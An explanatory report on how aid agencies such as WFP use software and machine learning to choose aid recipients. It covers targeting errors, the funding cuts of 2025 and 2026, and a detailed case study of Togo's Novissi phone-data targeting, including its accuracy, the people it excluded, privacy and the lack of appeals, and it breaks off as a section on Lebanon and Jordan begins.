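# Accountability to affected people when aid agencies use AI to choose recipients

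## How aid agencies choose recipients and what they owe the people affected

Humanitarian agencies give food, cash, shelter and medical care to people caught in wars, disasters and epidemics. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, are among the largest. Most of the agencies' money comes from governments as voluntary grants. It almost never covers everyone in need, so the agencies have to choose whom to help. Targeting means choosing which areas, households or individuals are eligible for aid. Prioritisation means choosing among eligible people when there is too little money for all of them. A recipient is a person or household that an agency selects. Affected people are all those for whom these decisions have consequences, including those the agency turns away.

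Aid agencies now use software at most stages of choosing recipients. Some of it is machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, but much of it is a simple formula or a database search. In either case, the agency has a duty to inform the people it serves, hear them, answer their complaints and correct harm. Aid workers call this duty accountability to affected people.

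### From need to delivery

Choosing recipients usually starts with analysts combining household surveys, market prices, weather records and satellite images to find the districts where hunger is worst. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, WFP staff laid projections of food insecurity and population estimates over a map of the damage. They sent teams to the worst-hit areas that fighting had not closed off, where they gave priority to households less able to recover.

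Agencies may then choose which households to help. In a sudden disaster, an agency may give "blanket" aid, which goes to everyone in an area, for about three months. After that it needs criteria. Staff may pick categories of people, such as households with a disabled member. They may ask a village committee to name the neediest, which is quick but needs supervision to prevent favouritism. If they have good data on each household, they may use a scorecard or a formula.

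WFP's *Targeting and Registration in Emergency Contexts* (2025) distinguishes targeting, which selects people, from registration, which collects and verifies information about who they are. Staff record names, birth dates, family members, phone numbers and identity numbers, and sometimes fingerprints or other body measurements. In many countries the record goes into SCOPE, WFP's main system for registering recipients and managing what they are due. Staff then search the list for people who appear more than once (deduplication) and review possible duplicates by hand (adjudication). To collect food or money, a recipient shows a card, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. People can ask questions or appeal through a complaint and feedback mechanism (a hotline, desk or committee), and WFP expects its offices to revise their targeting criteria in response to this feedback.

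The order of these steps varies a lot. In Somalia and South Sudan, WFP runs targeting, registration, deduplication and distribution as four separate steps over a long period. In Egypt, when refugees arrived from Sudan in 2023, it did everything in one three-minute encounter per person. In Sudan, people registered online first, with targeting to follow, and more than 6.7 million had registered by March 2025. WFP says merging the steps speeds delivery but may reduce accuracy and oversight.

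WFP advises offices to collect information about vulnerability during the first registration so that they can use it later to narrow the list of recipients. A family that registers for a distribution open to everybody may therefore lose its ration months later because of the details it gave. A fair test of the duty to inform is whether anyone told the family about this possibility when it registered.

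### What the software decides

Aid agencies use software mainly to produce plans or maps, or to produce results about named people.

| Use | Output | Whom it concerns | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planning | Where to buy, store and move food | No particular recipient | AI planning tool |
| Hunger forecasting | Areas where hunger is likely to worsen | Whole communities | Statistics and machine learning |
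| Household ranking | A poverty or vulnerability score | One household | Fixed formula, sometimes machine learning |
| Biometric matching | A match or no match | One person | Pattern recognition |
| Duplicate checks on names and identity numbers | Records that look alike | One person or household | Database search |
| Fraud flags | Records or transactions that look unusual | One person or household | Fixed rules or anomaly detection |

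WFP's SCOUT belongs to the first row. It helps planners decide where to buy food, where to store it and how to deliver it, based on prices, transport costs, delivery times and access. *5 Innovations Transforming How WFP Delivers Food Assistance* (allAfrica, 2026), which WFP wrote about its own tools, credits SCOUT with saving $6.2 million in 18 months. An error in SCOUT can leave a warehouse empty, but SCOUT does not choose who receives food.

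WFP launched HungerMap Live, a public platform, in January 2020 to monitor food security in more than 90 countries, with AI estimates for countries that lacked data. A new version in April 2026 added forecasts. In Somalia, WFP staff use the platform to help decide which communities to help first, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News report. They used it to identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, and then gave food to 48,000 people there. The report does not compare this with what surveys alone would have shown, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast added. WFP can reach only one in ten people in need in Somalia, and Simon Renk, who heads its vulnerability analysis there, told UN News that AI "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

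Neither tool decides about individuals, so an error in either differs from a wrong score on a family's file. Still, a forecast that ranks a district too low can leave everyone in it without food. They would have no decision to appeal, because none of them would have received a refusal.

The classic tool for ranking households is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits. Agencies use it because few people in a crisis have payslips, and anyone can understate an income. Researchers first survey a sample of households to measure what each one spends or consumes. They then fit an equation that predicts consumption by giving a weight to each trait, such as the number of children, the age and schooling of the head of household, or the material of the roof. Staff add up the weights for every household on the register and set a cut-off score below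 which a household qualifies. WFP's *Concerns Regarding the Use of Outcome Indicators During the Targeting Process* (2025) recommends selecting recipients by criteria that predict vulnerability well statistically, or that communities have validated, and keeping direct measures of hunger for choosing areas and checking results. The weights describe averages, so two families with the same recorded traits get the same score even if one has just lost its only earner. The weights can also become outdated. In Egypt, WFP was still selecting refugees in early 2023 with a formula from 2016.

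Newer models apply this logic to different traits. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that estimates poverty from satellite images, phone records and social media. These sources are appealing because a standard national household survey costs $1.5 to $2 million and goes out of date. Tan, Wang and colleagues caution that all such data are imperfect proxies, and that the estimates should complement conventional statistics, not replace them. A household would also have a harder time disputing the pattern of its phone calls than an official's description of its roof, which it can check for itself.

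Fraud flags raise a similar difficulty. For its online registration in Sudan, WFP used location checks, bank identity checks and analytics that look for anomalies, which are only records that differ from the others. Ten registrations from one phone may come from a fraudster or from the one person in a camp who owns a phone. Telling these cases apart depends on the person who reviews the flag and on whether the family gets to explain.

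### One person or the whole register

Biometric registration means recording people's fingerprints, irises or faces so that a machine can recognise them later. This recognition can serve two different purposes.

Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a person is who she claims to be. For example, when a woman presents her card at a food distribution, a scanner compares her fingerprint with the one on file for that card. If the two are similar enough, she gets her ration. The typical harm is a false rejection, in which worn skin, a dirty sensor or a poor first scan causes a genuine recipient to be turned away. Verification does not require a central database, because the card can hold the fingerprint record.

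Identification, or one-to-many matching, checks whether a person is anywhere in the register. Agencies use it to find duplicates when someone enrols. The system compares the new scan with every stored record, so it needs a central database, and the chance of a false match grows with the size of that database. Suppose comparing two different people produces a false match once in a million times. In a one-to-one check, that risk is negligible. In a search of one million records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Engineers can require a closer resemblance before the system reports a match, but then it misses more real duplicates. Whatever setting they choose, the system will wrongly flag some newcomers as duplicates, and they risk exclusion unless adjudication corrects the error.

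Agencies can also find duplicates without biometrics. WFP advises that comparing names and numbers may make biometric collection unnecessary where people hold reliable national identity documents. WFP's Building Blocks, a shared blockchain ledger, lets 159 organisations in Ukraine, Syria and Palestine see what aid each account has already received. WFP puts the savings since 2022 at $288 million, nearly all in Ukraine. That figure counts aid that agencies did not pay out, but it does not show how much of that aid, if any, was owed to people whom a check had blocked by mistake.

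### Exclusion error and inclusion error

Any selection method makes two kinds of mistake. Exclusion error is the share of people meeting the programme's own standard who do not receive aid. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who do not meet that standard.

In an invented village of 100 households, an agency has 30 places and wants to reach the 30 poorest households. Its method picks 21 of them and nine better-off households. Nine of the 30 poorest households get nothing, so the exclusion error is 30%. Nine of the 30 recipients are not among the poorest, so the inclusion error is also 30%. The two errors are always equal when there are as many places as poorest households, because every place that goes to a better-off household is one that a poor household loses. With P poorest households, K places and C correct choices, the exclusion error is (P − C)/P and the inclusion error is (K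 − C)/K.

They differ once the number of places changes. In the table below, the 100 households and their ranking stay the same, and only the budget changes.

| Places | Poorest households reached | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 of 30 | 47% | 20% |
| 30 | 21 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 27 of 30 | 10% | 46% |

With only 20 places, even a flawless method would miss ten of the 30 poorest. A budget cut therefore raises exclusion error even if the software stays the same.

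Error rates depend just as much on the standard used to measure them, so they are hard to interpret without knowing whom the programme promised to reach. *Measuring the Performance of Targeting Methods*, a chapter in a World Bank book on social assistance, gives an example of ten people, four of them below the poverty line, and a programme with two places. Whether the places go to the two poorest people or to the third and fourth poorest, the programme has a 50% exclusion error and no inclusion error when measured against the poverty line. If the standard is instead the poorest fifth of the population, the first choice has no errors and the second gives both places to the wrong people.

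WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) further divides these errors into design and implementation errors. Design errors occur when the criteria themselves miss people in need, while implementation errors occur when staff or partners apply sound criteria badly, for example because of a typing mistake or pressure from a local leader. The two need different remedies, since better training will not fix a bad formula. WFP reports that design errors in its country offices typically run from 5% to 20%, and tells offices never to tolerate 50% or more because that would be no better than random selection. That reasoning holds only where half the population qualifies. In the invented village, a lottery would reach nine of the 30 poorest on average, an error of 70%, so a method could do much better than a lottery and still break WFP's rule.

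According to the same note, an agency has to survey people who did not get aid to measure implementation exclusion error, and that costs extra. If it surveys only recipients, it can calculate only the inclusion error. An agency short of money may therefore know how many recipients should not be on its list, but not how many people were wrongly left off it.

When there is too little money to help every vulnerable household, WFP classes those it deliberately leaves out as "excluded by design" and does not count them in the error rate. In the village with 20 places, selecting exactly the 20 poorest households would give an exclusion error of zero, even though ten of the poorest 30 would be left out. This is sensible because it separates the quality of the method from the size of the budget, and WFP asks offices to report the households excluded by design as well. But the error rate alone does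 not include them.

### Why accountability is hard

Aid recipients cannot put pressure on an agency the way customers or voters can. They do not pay the agency, vote for its directors or choose it over a rival, and United Nations agencies are generally immune from suit in national courts. The agency depends on donors for income and on whoever controls a territory for access to it. WFP says donors can press for fast registration and distribution by threatening to withdraw funds, while local authorities try to bend the selection to their own agenda. Sameera Nori, who directs the Afghan aid organisation COAR, said local groups and communities are the first to feel a change in donors' priorities, as ICVA reported in *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report* (2026).

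Consent is weak for the same reason. A parent who needs food can refuse a fingerprint scan only if there is another way to get the food.

In practice, accountability to affected people has mostly meant telling communities about the selection criteria, consulting them, and running a complaint and feedback mechanism. These channels are now common, but there is little evidence that they change much. ALNAP, a research network that studies humanitarian performance, noted in 2022 that aid recipients reported little improvement in communication, consultation or feedback. In a later ALNAP briefing, *Accountability to affected populations*, Doherty finds the same gap between formal mechanisms and actual change, and argues that technical fixes will not close it without a shift in power.

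CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 200 organisations checked against a common humanitarian standard, is slightly more encouraging. Organisations that measure themselves against the standard over time do improve, most of all in the areas where performance is hardest to raise. However, these organisations volunteered, so they may have been more committed to begin with. The largest agencies have not yet undergone the same checks, and organisations that break their commitments have not consistently faced consequences.

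One of WFP's general instructions is to tell "beneficiaries" how to appeal a targeting decision, which leaves out the people with most reason to appeal, those who were not selected. For areas that staff cannot reach, WFP gives better advice, asking partners to explain the criteria and the right of appeal to whole communities.

### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

All of this became harsher as funding fell. Humanitarian spending dropped from a record $47.5 billion in 2022 to an estimated $33.3 billion in 2025, and 64 million fewer people received aid in 2025 than the year before, according to *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026), a report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna on ALNAP's latest review of the humanitarian system. Spending fell 20% in 2025 alone, and the United States and Germany accounted for nearly 90% of the decline, according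 to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). UN-coordinated appeals raised $16.6 billion that year, 35% of the amount requested.

Planners responded by shrinking their plans. In June 2025 the United Nations issued a "hyper-prioritised" appeal for $29 billion to help 114 million people, down from the original $44 billion, according to allAfrica's *Millions in Need Will Not Get Aid Unless Global Solidarity Revived*. The next year's plan was narrowed from the start, through choices that OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, called "excruciating decisions". OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need, aimed to help 135 million of them, and marked 87 million as the priority.

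Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that by December 2026 agencies had reached 95 million people under that plan, while 31 million with severe needs had received nothing. The 2027 appeal asks for $37 billion to help 148 million people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reports that about 234 million people are in need, so 86 million fall outside the plan even if the appeal is fully funded. UNHCR warned that nearly 8.3 million refugees and other displaced people could lose assistance, according to Al-Monitor's *8.3 mn refugees at risk due to 'severe' funding cuts* (2026).

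With figures like these, the staff who run a register often have to decide whom to cut from a list of people who all qualified last month, whereas a few years earlier they were often deciding whom to add. Evaluators who reviewed WFP's targeting from 2019 to 2025 found that selecting by vulnerability is fairer but costs more, and that sharper prioritisation leaves country offices with ethical dilemmas on which they want clearer guidance. A fixed budget also limits what an appeal can achieve. An appeal can correct a wrong birth date or add a missing child, but restoring one family means removing another unless the agency has kept some places in reserve.

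The cuts may also damage the information that agencies use to choose recipients. Heilprin (2026), in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data*, reports that monitoring systems and needs assessments are at risk. The measured decline so far is modest. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), 68% of crisis data across 22 operations is available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. Contact with the people affected seems to be faring worse, since CHS Alliance lists community engagement among the first functions that agencies cut.

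## Togo: ranking households by their phone records

Where household data are missing or out of date, an agency can try to estimate poverty from records that phone companies already keep. Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, did this in 2020 for the rural phase of Novissi, its pandemic cash programme. That phase used machine learning to pick poor districts from satellite images and poor people from their call records.

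Most of the evidence on how well the method worked comes from *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had designed the method for the government, so they were testing their own work, though they report its failures in detail.

### A cash programme run over mobile phones

The government launched Novissi on 8 April 2020 for informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, whose jobs had stopped under lockdown. The government had no register of poor households, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth, so it used a voter roll from late 2019. The roll had 3.6 million entries, about 87% of adults by the electoral commission's count, and each entry gave a home area and an occupation. People applied by dialling a code on any basic phone and answering a few questions in a text menu. The system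 then looked up the applicant's voter number in the roll, which required no machine learning. If the number belonged to an informal worker in an eligible area, the program paid about $22.50 a month to women and $20 to men, for three months, into a mobile money account. Roughly 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

The government wanted to extend Novissi to the countryside, where extreme poverty in Togo is worst. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash instead of goods, provided the money and helped to enrol and pay people. The first round came to $4 million, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* by J-PAL, a research network that includes several of the method's designers. GiveDirectly counts more than 138,500 rural recipients, and the project summary *Machine Learning and Mobile Data Improves Aid Delivery in Togo* puts the total at $10 million. J-PAL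 reports that women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months.

The World Bank's *Prioritizing the Poorest and Most Vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) lists the partners as the Ministry of Digital Economy, UC Berkeley, Northwestern University, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, and the charity GiveDirectly. The government set the rules, the phone companies supplied the data, university researchers calculated the scores, and GiveDirectly provided the cash. With the work divided this way, a refused applicant would have struggled to work out who had made the decision.

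### From satellite image to payment

The researchers started from a public map that divides Togo into squares 2.4 km wide and gives each one a relative wealth score. A model trained on satellite images and household surveys from neighbouring countries had estimated the scores from features visible from above, such as roofs and roads. The researchers averaged the scores in each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, giving more weight to squares with more people. These averages had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in a household survey, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The government opened the programme only to voters registered in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, so poor families registered elsewhere could not apply.

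To choose people within those cantons, the researchers needed a measure of poverty for at least some phone users. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute called a sample of subscribers who seemed, from their call records, to live in the eligible cantons. Interviews took about 40 minutes. About 35% of the people called agreed and finished, which left 8,915 usable interviews, and the researchers weighted the answers to account for people who had not responded. They estimated what each respondent lived on per day from 12 traits, using a proxy means test fitted to an in-person survey of 6,171 households from 2018 and 2019, rather than trying to measure everything a household consumes over the phone.

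The researchers had phone metadata for the same people from the country's two operators. Call metadata show who rang whom, when, for how long and through which tower, but not what was said. The operators also supplied records of text messages, data use and mobile money transfers. The researchers used these records to calculate roughly a thousand features per subscriber, such as the number of different contacts, the share of calls made in each prefecture (the unit above the canton), calls at night, and the balance before and after each money transfer.

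They then trained a model to predict the proxy means test from these features. It used gradient boosting, a technique that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. When they tested the model on respondents it had not been trained on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test. The location features alone gave a correlation of 0.35, so much of the predictive power came from where in the country a person made calls.

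Finally, before applications opened in November 2020, they ran the model on every subscriber on both networks, about 5.8 million phone numbers. When someone applied, the programme checked the voter number and looked up the score for that SIM card. If the score was below the cut-off, the person received mobile money. The programme set the cut-off according to its budget, which was enough for the poorest 29%.

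### How many of the poorest people it found

Aiken and colleagues tested the method by simulation. They used the model to rank the people in the phone survey, took the poorest 29%, and compared them with the poorest 29% according to the proxy means test. The two groups were the same size and overlapped by 47%, so exclusion error and inclusion error were both 53%.

The programme assessed individuals because the government had no data linking them to households. Among every 1,000 phone subscribers in the eligible cantons, the poorest 29% are 290 people. The model selects about 136 of them and misses 154, so 154 places go to people who are less poor. A lottery with the same budget would select 84 of the poorest 290.

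| Method, simulated for the rural programme | AUC | Exclusion error | Found among the 290 poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 0.70 | 53% | 136 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 0.64 | 61% | 113 |
| Farm workers first | 0.61 | 59% | 119 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 0.59 | 67% | 96 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% | 93 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 0.45 | 78% | 64 |

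AUC stands for "area under the curve" and summarises how well a ranking performs across all possible budgets, from enough for nobody to enough for everybody. For each budget, the curve plots the share of the poorest people who receive money against the share of everyone else who receives it by mistake. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1 and a lottery gives 0.5. In this study "the poorest" grows with the budget, so with money for 10% of people it means the poorest 10%. The more common version of AUC keeps that group fixed. By this measure, the rule that the government had used in Lomé would have done worse in the countryside than a lottery.

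Most accounts of Novissi repeat that phone targeting reduced exclusion errors by 4–21%. This is a relative reduction, and it combines two simulations. In the rural programme, the phone model's error rate of 53% was 13% lower than one geographic option's 61% and 21% lower than another's 67%. The 4% comes from a hypothetical nationwide programme, in which the phone model missed 50% of the poorest people and choosing the poorest cantons missed 52%. GiveDirectly overstates the result when it describes the method as 4–21% more accurate than the other options available at the time, because the range covers only the geographic options. In the nationwide simulation, giving all the money to farm workers missed 48%, slightly fewer than the phone model.

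The researchers also used the nationwide simulation to compare the phone model with methods that need data on every household. An index of household assets missed 46% of the poorest, a ten-question poverty scorecard 40%, and a proxy means test 37%. The phone model missed 50%, a rate 9–35% higher than theirs. Togo had no register of such data in 2020. The researchers also fitted and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, which understates its error rate.

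The 53% exclusion error is over WFP's 50% limit but below the 71% that a lottery would produce. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, all of which had an exclusion error of at least 44%. The 53% comes from a simulation on a survey of individual phone users, although Nowak describes it as the share of eligible households that the system excluded "as deployed". The true figure for the programme could be higher or lower.

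The standard of comparison is weak too, because nobody measured what people in the rural sample consumed. "Poorest" means poorest according to a formula that explains 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo. When the researchers fitted a separate formula to rural households only, it explained 17%. The 53% therefore measures how often two estimates of poverty disagree. Aiken and colleagues point out that including a person's prefecture in the formula helps any method that selects by prefecture. A phone model that relies heavily on call locations probably benefits in the same way. In the nationwide simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone model had a smaller advantage over geographic targeting.

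About 76% of the rural sample lived on less than $1.90 a day, then the international poverty line, and the poorest 29% lived on less than $1.18. In a population this poor, an inclusion error (paying someone by mistake) usually means paying one poor person ahead of a poorer one.

An alternative is to skip selection and divide the $4 million budget equally, which would have given each of the 154,238 registrants about $26. Aiken and colleagues compared the options by adding up a score for each person, (y + b)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where y is consumption, b is the transfer and ρ is 3. With this formula, the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of consumption, so a dollar counts eight times as much for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $2. Every selection method they plotted could score higher than equal payments if the programme chose the right number of recipients. In the rural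 cantons, phone targeting scored highest. The formula includes only consumption, so it leaves out resentment between neighbours and the loss of privacy.

### People without a phone or a score

The researchers drew their rural sample from the phone networks, so the 53% leaves out everyone without a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, half of rural adults owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). Ownership had probably risen by late 2020. Households that gave surveyors no phone number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

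Several people could apply from the same phone if each had a SIM card and a voter number. But a SIM card had a score only if someone had used it to make a call or send a text between March and September 2020, and 27% of the cards registered that November and December had not been used this way. Some of these people had probably bought a card to apply. A woman who applied with a new SIM card in her brother's phone would have had no score, even though the rules allowed her to apply that way.

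Others dropped out earlier. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average, because the text menu required some reading and familiarity with phones. These losses overlap, so multiplying the percentages would give the wrong total. The model identified 61% of the poorest survey respondents who had a voter card and managed to register, compared with 47% of the poorest respondents overall. Poor people who apply successfully may also use their phones in ways that the model associates with poverty.

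*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022), a study in Afghanistan, shows how much the treatment of people without phones matters. It used data from a government programme for the very poorest families in 80 villages of Balkh province. Villagers had ranked their neighbours by wealth, and staff had then visited the poorest to check whether they met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. The researchers asked households for permission to use their call records, and 99% of those with a phone agreed. The researchers then matched 535 of the surveyed households to records from one operator.

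Among these 535 households, a model trained on call records identified the "ultra-poor" nearly as accurately as survey measures of assets or consumption did. Combining all three worked best. The researchers then added households without phones, which were more often ultra-poor: 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others. Accuracy held up if a programme presumed that households without phones were ultra-poor, but was "quite poor" if it made them ineligible. Novissi paid only by mobile money, so it excluded these households. An agency could avoid this by paying people without phones in person, but it would need staff in the villages, which a remote system is meant to make unnecessary.

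The Afghan data also show that who counts as poorest can depend on how poverty is measured. Fewer than half of the families that villagers and staff had identified as ultra-poor were among the poorest 27% by assets or by consumption. If one method wrongly excludes a family, another method might have excluded it too.

### Tests for unfair errors

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Aiken and colleagues therefore compared people's ranks in the model with their ranks by measured consumption, looking for groups that the model consistently ranked as richer than they were. Women were not systematically more likely than men to be wrongly excluded. They found only small differences between ethnic groups, religions, age groups and types of household. No selection method they tested allocated payments to every group in proportion to its poverty, and the geographic methods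 had the largest gaps.

This test covered heads of household in the national survey whose phone numbers appeared in the call records. It shows that the model was roughly fair between men and women who had phones. It does not support the project summary's claim of a "fair cash distribution across demographics", because rural women were less than half as likely as rural men to own a phone.

Poverty maps need similar checks because they determine which places can take part at all. *Under the Radar* (Kondmann and Zhu, 2021) tested maps of more than 500,000 Indian villages based on light visible from space at night. It compared villages that had many members of scheduled tribes or scheduled castes, two groups with a long history of discrimination, to otherwise similar villages nearby. The models overestimated poverty in the tribal villages by about one percentage point and underestimated it in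 the scheduled-caste villages by 0.3 to 0.4 points. These average differences are small and would matter mainly for villages close to a cut-off, but they show that a model can be biased against a group without any data on who belongs to it.

In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) judged maps of the 13,985 smallest administrative units in Sri Lanka by the choices a government would make with them. A model that combined phone and satellite data found 83% of the poorest quarter, while night lights alone found 45%. The combined model's errors were about 11% larger in places that differed economically from their neighbours, such as a poor settlement in a better-off area. The 83% measures agreement with an index of household assets, which identified only 17 of the 25 poorest districts by consumption. Tan and colleagues write in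 their review of poverty mapping that a map's useful resolution depends on the scale at which its predictions hold, however small its squares are.

### Old models and changed behaviour

Togo had unusually fresh data, since the phone survey ended just before the rural programme began. To test the effect of older data, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on the 2018–2019 survey and the phone records of that time, then used it to pick out the poorest people in 2020. Precision, the share of selected people who were among the poorest, fell by 10–14%, which nearly wiped out the advantage over geographic targeting. A fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019 and so had no old score. An agency that reuses a phone model after a year or two without a new survey may be selecting people little better than it would with geographic targeting.

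People may also change how they use their phones once they know that it affects their income. The simplest phone method pays whoever spends least on calls and texts, so people can easily exploit it by calling less or moving their calls to another SIM card. Aiken and colleagues warn that this could happen if a programme uses the rule repeatedly. A score based on a thousand features is harder to manipulate, but only because applicants cannot tell what would change it. An agency that publishes its formula accepts some cheating so that it can explain its decisions, but an agency that uses a phone model usually gives up that ability.

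### Consent and the privacy of phone records

People in the phone survey agreed to take part before the researchers linked their answers to their call records. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* confirms that every respondent gave informed consent. The model then scored about 5.8 million phone numbers, but the consent that Aiken and colleagues describe covers only the people surveyed. Because the scoring came before the applications, people could not keep their records out of it by not applying, only by not using a phone.

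The call records contained phone numbers but no names. The researchers replaced each number with a code before analysing the data, stored the records on secure university servers and restricted access to them. They acknowledge that analysts can often still identify some of the people in coded records. The risk is considerable because analysts can use metadata to learn where a person sleeps and whom she calls, and to infer her religion or politics. A programme that pays people by phone also has to link each score back to a real phone number.

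Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked rural Togolese what they thought about such uses. They interviewed 124 people between 2021 and 2023, including 32 specifically about privacy, of whom 15 had received Novissi money, 13 had registered but received none, and four had not registered. In early phone interviews, many people did not know what an operator records, and some thought it kept the content of their calls. In a later round, many could not imagine how anyone might use the records, for good or ill, even after the researchers had explained them with pictures. The researchers needed laminated cards, patient interpreters and stories read aloud to start a real discussion. A text menu with five questions can hardly do as much, so consent given through one would not mean much.

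When the villagers did discuss privacy, they worried mostly about people close to them. Asked about their phone records, 11 of 15 worried about losing control of their money, usually to a spouse. Six worried about jealousy and four about shame. One woman had once had no food for her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. She said she would not mind the government knowing, because it was far away and might help. Only one man described the phone as a means of control that left its owner "nowhere to hide".

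The researchers also read out four stories about what the government might do with phone records, and 13 people responded. All approved of using the records to give money to the poorest, and all opposed using them to force poor people to work or to punish people who did not practise a religion. Ten doubted that the records would be accurate. One woman pointed out that the money in a person's account may belong to someone else, which is a plausible source of error in the model.

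These interviews are good evidence of what people feared from relatives and neighbours, but weaker evidence that they trusted the state. Village development committees helped recruit the participants, and many interviews took place in public. People also often assumed at first that the researchers worked for Novissi, and anyone hoping for a payment had a reason not to criticise the government that made it. Two of the study's five authors, Aiken and Blumenstock, had also helped design the targeting.

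Kahn and colleagues recommend limits on who may use phone records and for how long, and phone menus and messages that do not reveal who receives aid. Many people in Togo share phones, so a text message about a payment or refusal may reach a husband or neighbour from whom the applicant wanted to hide her finances.

### What a refused applicant could find out

People whom the model ranked as too well off received a text message saying they were not eligible at this time. Kahn and colleagues' account of the registration process does not mention any way to appeal. Aiken and colleagues count six ways people missed out, but do not measure how many of them later had an error corrected.

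Novissi did help people apply. According to the International Budget Partnership's *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*, radio advertisements invited people to text a number, a short questionnaire followed, and staff called those who needed more support. A government decree also called for transparency in how the programme spent its funds. None of these measures would have told a woman why her neighbour had qualified and she had not.

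Giving her a useful reason would have been difficult. The researchers can list the features that mattered most across all subscribers, such as the location of calls, calling at night, data use and mobile money, and could in principle do something similar for one person. But she couldn't dispute or act on a reason like "you made too many calls in this prefecture". She might know that her son uses the SIM card or that the money in her account belongs to a savings group, but the records don't show this. An appeal would work better if it bypassed the model, for example by replacing her phone score with her answers to the 12 questions of the proxy means test. That would let an honest applicant describe her circumstances, though it would also let people understate what they own.

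Nowak argues for a stricter rule, under which software may put cases in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. His own allocation model follows this rule, but so far he has trained it only on invented data. Under this rule, Novissi, with 154,238 registrants and money for 29% of them, would have had about 110,000 refusals to review. At ten minutes each, that is some 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. A large team could do it in a few months, which is a long time in an emergency. Reviewing only the cases of people who object would take far less time, but it would miss those who don't know they can object.

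### Later programmes and newer tests

GiveDirectly and several governments have since adapted the approach, and J-PAL gives figures for the main programmes. In Mzuzu, a city in Malawi, a 2025 pilot reached 12,800 low-income households, shortened the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and cut operating costs by 40%. In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly used phone data to choose 22,000 poor households in communities that host Rohingya refugees. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its tools supported payments to about 50,000 people within a government programme for some 280,000. J-PAL gives no exclusion errors for these programmes, so its figures do not show whether the model found the poorest people in Mzuzu or Kinshasa any better than it had in Togo.

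In Togo, Novissi's registration and payment platform has become part of a permanent social protection system, according to J-PAL. If phone scoring becomes permanent as well, the case for scoring people without their consent weakens. Kahn and colleagues note that international law allows governments to limit privacy rights in a crisis when this is necessary and proportionate. That argument is easier to make during a lockdown than for a routine programme that has time to ask for consent.

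A newer study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), examines when phone targeting is worth using. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues carried out a census of 106,000 households in 201 villages in Bangladesh. They measured consumption in about 5,000 of these households and asked villagers to rank one another, to compare phone data with surveys and local knowledge. According to J-PAL's summary, household surveys tend to identify poor people more accurately and suit smaller programmes. Phone data are more cost-effective when a programme has to screen many people on a small budget, because scoring one more person costs almost nothing.

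Saving on surveys matters more when a programme has little money per person. Novissi had about $26 for each registrant. If a survey visit cost $4 (an invented figure), surveying everyone would use 15% of the budget. In a programme with $500 per registrant, the same visits would use less than 1%, and accepting more errors to avoid that expense would make little sense. This comparison includes the agency's screening costs but not the harm to families wrongly refused aid.

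According to J-PAL, a 2026 study of four countries found that call and text records predict stable forms of poverty, such as owning few assets, better than conditions that change quickly, such as hunger or poor mental health. This helps explain why the method worked reasonably well for ranking long-term poverty in rural Togo. It is a more important limit for humanitarian aid, because after a flood or an attack, the people most in need may be those who had a decent income the month before, and their phone records may still make them look well off.

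## Lebanon and Jordan: eligibility formulas for cash transfers

Togo's government used phone records because it had no register of poor households. UNHCR and WFP in Lebanon and the government of Jordan already held large registers, and used them to estimate how poor each family was. The system in Lebanon was a proxy means test, which staff recalculated once a year. Jordan's system follows the same model, though the government keeps most of the details secret.

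### Scoring Syrian refugees from registration records

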